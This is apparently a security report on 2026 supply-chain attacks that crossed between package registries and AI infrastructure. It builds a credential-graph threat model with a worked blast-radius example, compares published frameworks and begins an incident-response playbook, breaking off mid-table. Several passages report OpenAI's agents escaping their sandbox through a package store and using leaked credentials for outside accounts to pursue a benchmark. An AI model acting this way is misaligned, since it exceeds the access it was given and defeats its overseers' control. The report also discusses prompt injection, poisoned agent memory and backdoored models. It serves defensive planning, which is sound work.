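In the table below, "packages" covers registries, build pipelines, publishing credentials and other channels that deliver code. It includes Cursor's extension marketplace because the marketplace works like a registry. "AI" covers model hubs, gateways, provider keys and agent tools. An attack crosses when the attacker uses access gained on one side to get into the other.

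| Case (2026) | Point of entry | Credential that carried it onward | Crossing | Exposure window | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | The compromised scanner Trivy | LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token | Packages to AI | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI quarantined the releases |
| LiteLLM gateways, April | A database flaw in gateways open to the internet | Keys in the gateway's database, with no known use | None seen | No malicious release | Each owner's upgrade |
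| Hugging Face, July | A flaw in OpenAI's package store, then a malicious dataset | Leaked user tokens, then cloud and cluster credentials | Packages to AI | About two days inside; no sign that users received altered files | Hugging Face cut off the agents and rebuilt its servers |
| Tensorlake, 8 October | A malicious commit under a maintainer's name | Tokens found on victims' machines | Packages to AI | At least 11 minutes | npm removed the release |
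| LiteLLM, 21 October | A leaked key to an agent platform | An owner's GitHub token | AI to packages, then back to AI | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 33 minutes on Docker Hub | LiteLLM withdrew the release and removed almost every account from its GitHub organisation |
| Cursor, 29 October | A storage key held by Fireworks AI | Credentials in stored agent sessions | AI to packages | 11 hours 8 minutes | Cursor removed the files and closed its marketplace |
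| Microsoft Agent Framework, 17 November | Unknown | Unknown publishing access | Packages to AI, attempted | 39 minutes over two releases | PyPI removed both releases and blocked the publisher |
| Mir2k's GGUF models, November | The attacker's own Hugging Face account | None | None | Up to seven days | Hugging Face disabled the repositories |

In four of the eight cases (both LiteLLM releases, Hugging Face and Cursor), the crossing changed the outcome. The Tensorlake and Microsoft malware looked for AI credentials or settings as part of a broader sweep, and nobody has reported any use of them. The worms that hit SAP and the Keyv storage library spread through ordinary JavaScript packages. These cases all involve AI development, so we can't use the proportion to estimate how often attacks cross in general.

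The argument for combining the plans has four steps:

1. Credentials for packages and for AI sit on the same machines.
2. Attackers use one side to reach the other.
3. A team can't contain an attack on one side without facts or actions from the other.
4. Two separate plans miss more than one joint plan costs.

### Credentials on the same machines

Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes screenshots of the data stolen in March, which show AI provider keys next to Amazon keys, Azure settings and Slack signing secrets, all captured while build pipelines were running. At LiteLLM itself, Boost Security found that the scanning job had access to both the publishing credentials and the provider keys.

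Most build pipelines probably don't hold this mixture. In SOCRadar's records, only about 7 per cent of the organisations had lost OpenAI keys, and about 15 per cent Amazon access keys. The real share with model keys must be higher, because the OpenAI count leaves out other providers and a scanner can read only the secrets available to its own job. Still, a typical organisation in that data was mainly exposed to ordinary cloud theft.

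A company can also keep the two apart. Comet, which makes tools for monitoring AI applications, had some of its pipeline runs exposed in March. According to Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, the secrets were all credentials for automated tests, and no production credentials were affected.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes LiteLLM as the one dependency with access to every model credential in an organisation. That is true when LiteLLM runs as a gateway server, but when it is installed as a library on a laptop, it may have access to one key or none. In March, the official gateway image was not compromised. This step of the argument is therefore strongest for gateways, AI developers' laptops, and the release pipelines of companies that make AI tools.

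### Attackers who cross

Trend Micro concluded that TeamPCP's March campaign was not aimed at AI infrastructure in particular and that it hit LiteLLM incidentally, whereas the October attacker was mainly after provider keys. Ankura (2026) notes that nobody has established a link between the two attacks. If separate groups carried them out, more than one group has crossed between software supply chains and AI infrastructure.

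An attacker who compromises a package can reach AI systems with no special effort, because a credential stealer collects whatever credentials are on the machine. Attacks in the other direction, from an AI system into a software distribution channel, are rarer and do more damage, because access to one company then extends to all its customers. This happened at LiteLLM in October and at Cursor. Both companies make AI tools and distribute software, so a company that publishes no software is at less risk from this kind of attack.

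The Hugging Face case fits the argument for one threat model awkwardly. OpenAI's agents used OpenAI's own package store only to get onto the internet, so a joint plan at Hugging Face wouldn't have covered the store. The case better supports OpenAI planning for its package store and its agent tests together.

### What each side needs from the other

Gateways are hard to find without a list of installed packages. Check Point's researchers warned that LiteLLM is built into many other AI platforms, so it can run in places where nobody installed it on purpose, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*. An AI team that checks only the gateways it set up itself would miss these copies. The package team has that list but may not know that some of the installations hold provider keys.

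A software fault can also look like an attack. From 4 to 10 July, two LiteLLM versions broke prompt caching for customers who ran Claude Code through Amazon's model service. Prompt caching lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed. LiteLLM reported that affected teams' daily spending rose two to three times for the same work, while every request still succeeded. Anyone watching the bill could reasonably have suspected LLMjacking. To rule it out, they needed to know which gateway version was running and what had changed in it.

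Revocation, more than any other part of the response, needs to cover both AI infrastructure and the software supply chain. When Cursor revoked the key that Fireworks had lost, the attacker reportedly still held a marketplace credential, which a list of AI suppliers' keys would not have included.

The November cases fit less well. Someone who downloaded one of Mir2k's models has to clean the machine and replace the passwords on it, as after any trojan. With Microsoft's package, the missing facts were in the cloud account's logs, which would normally belong to neither a package team nor an AI team. Responders need to reach whoever controls the credential, who may be on a third team.

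### What a package-only or AI-only plan would have prevented

For people who install software, a good package-only plan would have been enough in four of the eight cases. Pinning versions with hashes, or waiting a few days before installing new releases, would have kept out both LiteLLM releases, the Tensorlake release and the Microsoft release.

Comet is a good example of such a plan at work, and a joint plan would have added little. Its production services used pinned versions. It had every engineer, product manager and solutions engineer scan their machines, and the newest LiteLLM version anyone found was 1.82.4, which was clean. It also replaced the exposed test credentials within hours, before the investigation had finished.

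A good AI-only plan would have handled two more cases. Pinning would have protected users of Mir2k's models, and upgrading promptly would have protected owners of vulnerable gateways.

Hugging Face could have protected itself by giving its dataset workers fewer credentials, a measure that belongs in any plan for running a model hub. Revoking leaked tokens sooner would also have helped. OpenAI found that its agents had used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on other services during the same incident.

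Promptly revoking leaked secrets, which any decent procedure for handling them covers, would have prevented even more. At LiteLLM it would have closed the October attacker's way in, and at Aqua Security it would probably have cut off TeamPCP's route to LiteLLM in March.

That leaves the makers of the software. After March, LiteLLM set up a working group to build threat models and audit its build process and dependencies, according to Dholakia and Jaff. The October attacker overrode the hardened release process from outside, through the agent platform. At Cursor, a rule against keeping credentials in agent sessions would have stopped the attack. But to see why that rule mattered so much, someone had to connect a supplier's read-only key with old session records, internal services and finally the marketplace.

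Attacks tend to look preventable in hindsight, but Aqua, LiteLLM and apparently Cursor all left a dangerous credential working in the same year. The better argument for a joint plan is that it limits the damage when an ordinary measure, such as revoking credentials, fails.

### What separate plans miss and what a joint one costs

Nobody has measured this, so the last step of the argument is the weakest. A rough calculation for stolen model access shows that the saving from a joint plan depends on whether the company already limits its spending. If thieves run up a pessimistic $8,333 an hour, a joint plan that gets the provider key revoked three hours sooner saves about $25,000. If the company already has a hard limit of $1,000 a day, the plan saves at most $1,000, or $2,000 if the three hours run past midnight. The limit takes a few minutes to set, while several teams have to write and rehearse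 a joint plan, then revise and rehearse it again whenever the systems change.

A publishing credential has no such limit. Every extra minute a malicious release stays up can add victims, mostly other companies. In October, according to TecnoAndroid, the release stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after security companies had spotted it. A joint plan is therefore probably worthwhile for companies like LiteLLM and Cursor. For a company that uses AI tools, releases nothing and has set spending limits, the evidence doesn't support fully merging its plans.

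### Objections

Most of these attacks were ordinary credential theft. The technology blog Tech Trenches wrote of the October break-in that "No AI was needed for any of it", and Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, observed that it involved no model. Check Point told ITPro that the two flaws it found in the gateway belong to well-understood classes of error, such as missing permission checks, which all have established fixes.

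This is correct, and it counts against a separate AI security plan at least as much as against a joint one. If the thief wants credentials and doesn't care which system they open, it makes sense to organise the response around credentials. But the company may not need a new document for that, because it could add gateways and agent platforms to its existing plan for identity systems and password stores. Li Zhao of the security company Black Duck made a similar suggestion to ITPro, and Wiz argues that gateways should be among a company's most closely guarded systems. This approach fails for prompt injection, which general security plans rarely cover, because no credential is stolen at the start and the attacker needs only text that the agent will follow.

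Jaushin Lee of Zentera told Help Net Security that manipulated model weights, poisoned vector stores (databases of text that AI applications search, often used as an agent's memory) and compromised MCP servers were still mainly found in research and at conferences. The exceptions in 2026, such as dforge-mcp and Mir2k's models, delivered ordinary malware, and none of the cases involved trained backdoors or tampered agent memory. A joint threat model should list attacks on model weights and agent memory, since Lee warns that a single campaign could make them real, but it would be a mistake to spend much of the budget on them now.

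Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell defences. Neely points out that the detailed analysis of October's malware came from a firm selling protection against that kind of attack. *AI Security and the Expanding Software Supply Chain Attack Surface*, published by Xygeni, which sells supply chain security products, shows how this can affect the argument. One of its headings describes AI security and supply chain security as the same problem, but in the list of questions at the end, the answer to whether they are the same is "Not exactly".

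The main evidence for crossing doesn't depend on these companies, though. LiteLLM described its own unrevoked key, Cursor its own stored credentials, and OpenAI its own escaped agents. Companies have little reason to invent such mistakes, although they may play them down, as LiteLLM may have done with its figure of 40 minutes in March. The estimates of scale do come mostly from vendors. CloudSEK itself said that its count of 2,500 organisations was reconstructed exposure that needed independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). So there is good evidence that attackers can cross, but much weaker evidence of how much a typical company stands to lose.

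The most practical objection is that a model covering packages, hubs, gateways, keys and agents could become a long checklist that nobody opens during an incident. LiteLLM's leaked key was already on a list in May, and a longer list would not have helped. A joint model can avoid this only by staying short, for instance by covering just the credentials that give one system access to another, but it would then leave out most of what the merger was meant to combine.

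### Alternatives to a full merger

The simplest alternative is to keep two plans and share an inventory of credentials that records where each one is stored, what it gives access to and who can revoke it. Neely asks whether anyone in a company could list the systems that used a compromised component and the keys that would need to change. This inventory and a list of installed packages would answer that question. The inventory would also have shown LiteLLM that its experimental agent platform held an owner's token. It would not have revealed the danger at Cursor unless someone had also recorded what the stored sessions contained.

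The two plans also need agreed handovers. For example, when the package team finds a malicious release, it would immediately send the AI team a list of affected machines, and the AI team would revoke the provider keys on them without waiting for proof of theft.

Handovers work less well when the teams disagree. One team may want to revoke a token at once while another is still looking for a file-wiping monitor like the one in the Tensorlake case. LiteLLM stopped most development when it removed almost everyone from its GitHub organisation, and a package team probably couldn't order that alone. Somebody needs the authority to make such decisions for both teams, including at weekends.

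Lee would instead spend the money on separating development environments from one another. He thinks this reduces more risk per dollar than monitoring AI tools because it limits the damage whatever the attacker's method. His company sells products for this, but Comet's experience supports his view, as does the damage a single over-privileged agent platform did at LiteLLM. He adds that proper separation takes time and cooperation between departments, and that a company facing an audit may have to start with monitoring. Separation also can't be complete, since a release pipeline needs permission to publish and a gateway needs provider keys.

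A small company where the same three people run everything can merge the two plans completely with almost no extra work, and it has no need for separate ones. A large company that releases software is probably best served by one short threat model of the routes between its systems and one person in charge during an incident, while the package, AI and cloud specialists keep their own detailed procedures. The main difference between this and two plans with a shared inventory is that somebody is responsible for tracing the routes before an attacker does. A large company that releases no software could start with the shared inventory and the handovers, and add the rest if a rehearsal shows that people are waiting for each other.

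## A combined threat model

To trace the routes between its systems, a company first lists what it wants to protect, who might attack and where they could get in. It can then draw the routes as a graph and use a short program to find everything an attacker could reach from any starting point.

### What to protect

The list of assets should cover source code, model weights, datasets, keys, and the instructions and memory of the company's agents. An attacker who reads one of these does different damage from an attacker who changes it, so the threat model should record both kinds of damage.

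| Asset | If an attacker reads it | If an attacker changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and release workflows | Trade secrets leak, with any credentials left in the files | Malware reaches customers under the company's name |
| Model weights | The thief can run or resell the model | The model may misbehave on certain inputs |
| Datasets | Personal or confidential data leaks | Models trained on the data may learn a backdoor |
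| Keys and tokens | The thief can use them | The attacker adds a key of their own and can come back later |
| Agent instructions and memory | Internal details leak | The agent works for the attacker, possibly in later sessions too |
| Logs and stored agent sessions | Prompts leak, with any credentials in them | Investigators lose their evidence |

The last two rows are the easiest to forget. *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* recommends vetting MCP servers and rules files (standing instructions for a coding assistant) as carefully as libraries. Stored sessions belong on the list because the Cursor attacker found working credentials in them.

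A company can leave out the rows for assets it doesn't have. One that only calls hosted models has no weights or training data to protect. A company that trains its own models needs both rows, although it is hard to say how urgent they are. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in seven other countries, says that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but it describes no specific attack.

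### Attackers, entry points and trust boundaries

How far attackers go depends partly on what they want. Resellers of model access want provider keys and may go no further. Worm writers want publishing credentials, and TeamPCP wanted anything that would get it into the next company. OpenAI's agents were after a benchmark and had no criminal motive. But a thief can sell whatever they don't need, so a company shouldn't assume that a stolen credential is safe because the attacker had no use for it.

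The threat model should also include insiders. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that employees with access to model storage could alter a model and leave few traces, and that it is dangerous to assume models are secure because a company developed and stored them itself.

The entry points in the 2026 cases were malicious releases, uploaded datasets and models, leaked keys, gateways open to the internet, and keys held by suppliers. Text that an agent reads is also an entry point.

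A trust boundary is a point where a system starts acting on something from outside its owner's control. pip crosses one when it runs a stranger's build code, and so does an agent that reads a web page. Cursor's boundary with Fireworks AI was a key that the supplier held. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that AI models generally need unencrypted data to work. Encryption therefore can't protect data inside the system that runs the model, so the company has to decide which systems may hold readable data.

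### The credential graph

Each node in the graph is a host, a credential, a service or an artefact. An arrow runs from one node to another when control of the first gives control of the second. Control has a slightly different meaning for each type of node:

- Host: the attacker can run code on it.
- Credential: the attacker has a copy and can use it.
- Service: the attacker can administer it.
- Artefact: the attacker can publish a changed version.

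Read access also creates an arrow if the files contain credentials. Cursor's read-only key at Fireworks AI had such an arrow.

The blast radius of a node *s* is the set containing *s* and every node reachable from it by following arrows. In symbols, B(s) = {s} ∪ {v : a path of arrows leads from s to v}.

Suppose a small company publishes one package and one model, and runs one AI gateway. Its developer's workstation, W, holds three credentials.

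| Node | Gives control of |
|---|---|
| W, the workstation | G, H and K |
| G, a GitHub token | P |
| H, a model hub token | M |
| K, the gateway's master key | Y |
| P, the build pipeline | U and R |
| U, a publishing credential | A |
| Y, the gateway | O1, O2, O3 and G |
| A (the package), M (the model), R (a cloud role), and O1 to O3 (provider keys) | Nothing else in this example |

The gateway stores the provider keys and the same GitHub token that is on the workstation. The gateway might have the token because someone connected a coding tool to it months ago.

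### Computing the blast radius

Breadth-first search finds the blast radius by exploring outwards one step at a time:

1. Mark the starting node and put it in a queue.
2. Take the node at the front of the queue and look at every arrow leaving it. If an arrow leads to an unmarked node, mark that node and add it to the back of the queue.
3. Repeat step 2 until the queue is empty. The marked nodes are the blast radius.

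Starting from W, the search reaches G, H and K after one step and P, M and Y after two. After three steps it reaches U, R and the provider keys O1, O2 and O3, and after four it reaches the package A. The total is 1 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 13 nodes, which is the whole graph.

The marks keep the search from looping forever. If the company's developers install their own package, an arrow runs from A back to W, creating the kind of loop through which worms spread.

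The search looks at each arrow at most once, so a laptop can search a graph with 10,000 nodes and 100,000 arrows in less than a second. Collecting the arrows takes much longer, since every secret that a pipeline job can read is an arrow. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends documenting the authentication mechanisms of an AI application, including trust relationships and privilege boundaries. A company that has done this already has much of the graph. Other companies can limit the work by starting with the credentials that lead from one system into another.

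Suppose the company instead has two separate maps. The package team's map has W, G, P, U, R and A, and the AI team's has W, H, K, M, Y and the three provider keys.

| Starting point | A similar event in 2026 | Full graph | Package-only map | AI-only map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | A malicious package or editor extension on a laptop | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| K | LiteLLM's leaked agent-platform key | 10 | Not on the map | 5 |
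| Y | Break-ins to exposed gateways | 9 | Not on the map | 4 |
| G | The GitHub tokens stolen from LiteLLM's engineers | 5 | 5 | Not on the map |
| P | The compromised Trivy scanner | 4 | 4 | Not on the map |
| H | The leaked user tokens that OpenAI's agents found | 2 | Not on the map | 2 |

For an infected workstation, the two maps together are complete, so two teams that compared their lists would not miss any nodes. The maps have 6 and 8 nodes and share only W, for a total of 13.

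Comparing lists doesn't help when a master key (K) leaks. The AI team would find the gateway and the provider keys and stop at five nodes. The package team would not investigate, because K is not on its map. Neither map has the arrow from the gateway to the GitHub token, which leads to the pipeline, the cloud role, the publishing credential and the package. The LiteLLM attacker took this kind of route in October.

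The team that guards the package can also search backwards from A, following arrows from head to tail. This search reaches U, P, G, W, Y and K, so an attacker could start at any of these six points and end up publishing a malicious release. The package-only map leaves out two of them, the gateway and its master key.

### Which arrows to cut

A control removes an arrow or makes it much harder to follow. Removing the arrows from P to U, from H to M and from K to Y reduces the workstation's blast radius from 13 nodes to 6.

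| Arrows cut | Reachable from W | Reachable from K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| P to U | 11 | 8 |
| H to M | 12 | 10 |
| K to Y | 9 | 1 |
| All three | 6 | 1 |
| Y to G only | 13 | 5 |

**Pipeline to publishing credential.** npm's staged publishing cuts this arrow if the pipeline can only stage releases and the maintainer approves them from a different machine. Trusted publishing doesn't, because malware inside the pipeline can also request the short-lived identity, as the TanStack attack showed. Staged publishing also requires G to be an ordinary token to cut the arrow. If G belongs to an organisation owner, the attacker may be able to change the workflow's settings or the approval rule, as at LiteLLM, and the workstation's blast radius goes back up from 6 to 8.

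**Hub token to model.** A read-only token is enough to download models, so the token on the workstation should not have write access. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends access controls on model storage and cryptographic signatures against tampering with weights. The company still needs a write token somewhere to publish its model. If it moves that token into the build pipeline, a new arrow runs from P to M, and the model is again reachable from the workstation through G and P. Model releases therefore need the same approval step as package releases.

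**Master key to gateway.** A network rule can make the gateway accept administrative requests only from one separate machine, so that a copied master key is useless anywhere else. Giving the developer a virtual key with a budget is easier and protects the workstation just as well. A company should do both, because the virtual key removes only the arrow from W to K. The arrow from K to Y remains, so without the network rule, a master key leaked through a public repository would still give access to everything behind the gateway.

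The six remaining nodes are the workstation, its three credentials, the pipeline and the cloud role R. R is now the biggest worry, because if it can read a secret store that contains the provider keys, the blast radius rises from 6 to 9 even with the gateway closed. Cloud roles often have such wide access, so the next step would be to narrow R's permissions or give the role only to the pipeline jobs that need it.

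Node counts are a poor guide to what to do first, because the graph ends at the company's own boundary while the package A continues onto the machines of everyone who installs it. The gateway cut ranks first by node count, removing four nodes from the workstation's blast radius and nine from the master key's, but a company that releases software should usually cut the arrow from P to U first. A company that releases nothing has no such arrow and can start with the gateway cut and spending limits at its model providers.

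Deleting unneeded credentials should come first because it takes almost no effort. Removing the GitHub token from the gateway cuts the master key's blast radius from 10 to 5. It doesn't reduce the workstation's, because the workstation has its own copy of the token, so a company that tested its controls only against an infected laptop would see no benefit. The search is worth running from at least a workstation, the pipeline and every key that a supplier holds.

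### Published frameworks on the same graph

Several published frameworks cover parts of this graph. SLSA 1.2 grades how producers manage source code and build software. The Coalition for Secure AI lists threats to data, models, applications and infrastructure, with a mitigation for each. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit, catalogues attackers' techniques against computer systems in general (ATT&CK) and against AI systems (ATLAS). OWASP publishes one top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. SafeDep's *Threat Modeling the AI-Native SDLC* covers software development with coding agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded an earlier publication into the joint guidance that the NSA and other agencies co-signed in March.

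| Framework | Parts of the graph it covers best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA | G, P, U and A | Gateways, provider keys and cloud roles |
| Coalition for Secure AI | M, the data behind it, and access to Y | Where a stolen key leads next |
| Chang and colleagues | Most node types, as separate threats | The arrows, and a full set of controls |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Theft and intrusion on W, P and R | Attacks specific to models |
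| MITRE ATLAS | M and the systems around it | Controls, and much of agent behaviour |
| OWASP's two lists | Agents on W, and applications that use M | Anything outside each top ten |
| SafeDep | W, P and the packages that agents install | M, Y and most of what happens to provider keys |
| NCSC-NZ | M, datasets, software and suppliers | Stolen keys and build pipelines |

SLSA is the most precise of these, though its scope is limited. Its *Threats & mitigations*, written for version 1.0, includes the case of a build that uses the right pipeline but takes its source from an unofficial copy of the repository. The remedy is a program that compares the recorded source with an expected value. This check would have rejected LiteLLM's October release.

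The expected value has to be stored where the attacker can't change it. SLSA suggests that two people review any change to it, but the LiteLLM attacker held three people's tokens. Users who keep their own record of the expected repository don't depend on the producer's reviewers.

Version 1.2 adds a track for source code, whose third level requires the project to enforce its technical controls continuously. A user who required that level should have been able to reject a release made after someone switched off branch protection. This would matter most against an attacker who puts malware in the genuine repository, because the comparison of names would still pass.

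SLSA explicitly does not address the last threat on its list (I), use of default credentials, so it does not cover LiteLLM gateways that still accept the default master key. A package's SLSA level also gives no information about its dependencies.

SLSA's *threats overview*, a draft page, also describes the supply chain as a graph, but one of sources, builds, dependencies and packages. That graph has no loops, because a package can't be an ingredient of itself. It works well for tracing where a file came from. A credential graph traces where an attacker can go, so it has to include keys and allow loops.

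The Coalition for Secure AI comes closest to recommending the controls behind the H and K cuts, with key rotation and role-based permissions that limit each key to certain operations. However, its tables cover each threat separately, so they explain how to protect a key but not what else that key gives access to.

Chang and colleagues have the broadest list, with 19 attacker objectives and a supply chain section of 22 threat types in four groups:

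- Unsafe model files: 7 types
- Tampering with models: 5 types
- Compromised dependencies and distribution: 5 types
- Harmful behaviour at runtime: 5 types

Credential theft comes under a separate objective, privilege compromise, rather than any of these groups. Malicious packages come under supply chain compromise, and running up a victim's bill comes under availability abuse. The October attack on LiteLLM would therefore get at least three labels, with nothing to connect them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one technique can be a step in a longer attack, but leave users to work out the steps.

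This taxonomy calls for some caution. Some codes have different meanings in different parts of the report. For example, objective 5 is "System Manipulation" in the discussion of European law and "Persistence" in the appendix, so teams that use the taxonomy to label incidents should record the names as well as the numbers. The report also compares frameworks on seven dimensions, and only Cisco's own gets a full "yes" on all of them.

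Chang and colleagues' criticism of MITRE and OWASP is more useful. They point out that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and prescribes no controls, and that OWASP's lists stop at ten risks each and give little detail on how an attack would appear. Both are still useful. Documented attacks are a good source of arrows that someone has followed, and ten items are few enough for a development team to read. OWASP's agent list includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory, which the credential graph handles badly.

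SafeDep names nine threats, from invented package names to missing records of what an agent did. Its framework is the only one of these built around an agent that chooses and installs packages by itself. One of the nine threats is especially relevant to the arrow from G to P. An agent running inside a build pipeline has the pipeline's secrets, so whoever influences the agent gains access to them. SafeDep recommends its own products against all nine, but a company could get most of the benefit from other tools that do the same jobs.

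For each risk, NCSC-NZ's guidance includes a question for managers, such as how they would avoid harm from a third party's poor security. It tells organisations to perform threat modelling and to maintain an incident response plan for their AI supply chain. Its risk sections cover data, models, software, hardware and suppliers, but not stolen keys or compromised build pipelines, which were behind most of the serious attacks of 2026. The gap is deliberate, because the guidance concentrates on what is unique to AI and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. However, a company that followed only this document would have a threat model without the connections between its AI systems and everything else. The agencies also cover AI agents in separate guidance, reported in Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*.

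A company could reasonably use SLSA for its release process, guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI for its models and guidance from OWASP for its agents. It would still have to draw its own credential graph, because the connections depend on where it has left each key.

### Stale graphs

A graph goes out of date as the infrastructure changes. One drawn the previous quarter might have omitted both LiteLLM's experimental agent platform and its temporary approval rule.

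Companies can rebuild much of the graph automatically from cloud permissions, repository settings and scans for secrets. But scanners miss some credentials, as they did in the leaked Claude Code settings files, so the real blast radius may be larger than the graph shows. Responders shouldn't assume that a credential missing from the graph is safe.

### Unequal arrows

Breadth-first search treats every arrow as certain, but reading a token from a plain text file takes a second, while using a repository token to get a publishing credential may take days and may fail.

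A more detailed model assigns each arrow a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Suppose an attacker on the workstation finds the GitHub token with probability 0.9, uses it to take over the pipeline with probability 0.5, gets the publishing credential with probability 0.3 and then publishes with certainty. The chance of a malicious package is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.135. If the same attacker finds the hub token with probability 0.9 and can use it to write to the model with probability 0.8, the chance of a tampered model is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. On these figures, the H to M cut blocks the much more likely attack, although it removes only one node. To find the most likely route in a large graph, a program can replace each probability with its negative logarithm and run a standard shortest-path search.

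These numbers are invented, and little published data exists to replace them. Multiplying them also assumes that the steps are independent. This probably makes long routes look less likely than they are, because an attacker skilled enough to complete the second step is more likely to complete the third.

One of the few measured rates is how often models suggest packages that don't exist, which gives attackers an entry point. SafeDep cites a 2025 USENIX Security study of 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models suggested didn't exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open-source models. About 45 per cent of the invented names came up again when researchers repeated the query. Models have changed a great deal since, so these rates are probably out of date.

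Most companies need only three grades for an arrow: attackers have followed one like it in a reported incident, an ordinary attacker could follow it, or following it would take a new software flaw. Exact probabilities would mostly suggest false precision.

Some arrows also need two credentials at once. If two people must approve a release, an attacker needs both of their tokens, and the simple search gets this wrong however the company draws it. The company can instead draw each approver's token as a node and mark the release as reached only when the search has reached enough of them. At LiteLLM, this would have shown that the build pipeline could read two engineers' tokens, so one break-in was enough to satisfy a two-person rule.

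### Models that misbehave without malware

In the worked example, M has no outgoing arrows, so it looks harmless for an attacker to reach it. If M is a pickle file, the graph is missing an arrow, because loading the file can run code. If M is a safetensors file, the graph is correct but still misleading, because a developer might accept insecure code from a model with a trained backdoor, even though nobody has stolen a credential or run malware.

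The same is true of agent instructions and memory. A false entry in an agent's memory changes what the agent is likely to do, perhaps weeks later and only on some requests. It doesn't give anyone control of the agent the way a password gives control of an account.

Yang and colleagues explain why one method can't cover both kinds of risk. Whether a server has a known flaw is a yes-or-no question that a fixed rule can answer, and breadth-first search answers questions of this kind. Testing whether a model resists manipulation is a statistical problem that requires many attempts and a judgement of each response.

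A company can add a second type of arrow, drawn as a dashed line, to show influence. Dashed arrows run from M to every repository where a coding agent based on M writes code, and from a shared document to every agent that reads it. Searching along both types of arrow gives a much larger set, which is too broad for deciding what to revoke but useful for deciding where a person must review a model's output before anything acts on it.

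NCSC-NZ recommends testing models before use and periodically afterwards, and comparing several models trained on different data, since a poisoned model's output may differ from the others'. It acknowledges that such comparisons are complex and may not be practical where the risk is low. Testing can also miss a hidden trigger. A company that uses other people's models would probably do better to focus on reviewing their output and limiting what an agent may do with it.

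## An incident response playbook

The credential graph shows what an attacker could reach, and a playbook sets out who cuts off that access and in what order. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) write in *When the Playbook Breaks* that most organisations now keep a list of their AI systems, but far fewer have decided what they would do if an attacker compromised one.

### What existing playbooks cover

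*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is one of the fullest guides to AI incidents. It contains six sample playbooks: one for poisoned training data, one for prompt injection, three for tampering with an agent's memory or the documents a model searches, and one for theft of cloud credentials through the metadata service. None starts from a malicious package, because CoSAI leaves general incident response to existing guidance such as NIST's.

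The framework is also inconsistent about stolen keys. Its quick-start table puts revoking leaked keys under containment, but its executive summary mentions keys only later, under eradication and recovery. The table is right, since a thief can keep using a key while the company looks for the root cause.

| Guidance | Most useful for | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 | The overall structure and who is responsible for what | Almost every specific step |
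| CoSAI | Model inventories, roles, prompt injection and poisoned memory | Malicious packages and stolen publishing credentials |
| CISA's AI playbook | Sharing information with the government and other companies | Containment |
| A vendor's instructions after one attack | Cleaning the affected machines and listing the keys to replace | Models, agent memory and the company's own releases |

CISA (2025) published its playbook through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook describes how to share information voluntarily and what CISA may do with that information. CISA planned to update it periodically, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a public database of malicious packages. The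 database helps a company find out whether it has been affected, but not decide what to do next.

NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, held a workshop in May 2026 on whether the existing guidance is sufficient. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the workshop's opening slides, sets out a plan to update response practice for attacks on AI. Its examples of supply chain compromise are models, datasets, hardware and firmware, but not software packages, which caused most of the trouble in 2026.

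### One company and its owners

The playbook below is for the small company in the threat model, which publishes one package and one model and runs one AI gateway. Suppose it has 40 employees, and five of them own the steps:

- The incident lead declares the incident, can take the product offline, and settles disagreements.
- The platform engineer owns the GitHub organisation, the build pipeline, the registry accounts and the internal package mirror.
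- The cloud engineer owns the cloud accounts, the servers and the logs.
- The AI engineer owns the gateway, the accounts with model providers and the model hub, and the agents' settings and memory.
- The IT administrator owns laptops, staff accounts and editor extensions.

Each of them needs a deputy with the same access. LiteLLM's malicious Docker images stayed up longer in October because staff had to wake the people who could remove them.

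CoSAI's example table of responsibilities makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and has an engineer do it after consultation with legal and compliance staff. That is reasonable for a model that gives biased answers, but when someone has stolen keys, the incident commander should be able to act first and tell legal and compliance staff afterwards.

### Before an incident

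The platform engineer keeps a software bill of materials (SBOM) for every build and container image, and the IT administrator collects the same kind of list from laptops. The AI engineer keeps the equivalent for models, often called an AI bill of materials, which records each model's source, exact version, file format, base model and training datasets, and any fine-tuned or quantised copies the company has made. CoSAI recommends adding prompts to this inventory. Extensions, skills and MCP servers belong in it too, because package lists usually omit them.

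The inventory has to keep its history, because a list of what is installed today is not much use if someone rebuilt the affected server an hour ago. Container tags cause the same problem. As Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out, finding the tag "latest" in a deployment file doesn't show which image ran, so the server should record the image's hash every time it starts.

A good inventory also saves work by showing which incidents don't affect a company. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package in May, LiteLLM announced that its gateway was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. A company with an SBOM could have confirmed this itself and checked whether its own code had installed the package on the same server.

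The key inventory is the credential graph plus the steps for revoking each credential. Every quarter, each owner should revoke one credential of each type they control and then try to use it. If it still works, the revocation procedure has the flaw that let attackers back into Trivy. The owner should also look for access that survives the revocation.

| Credential | How to cut it off | What may survive |
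|---|---|---|
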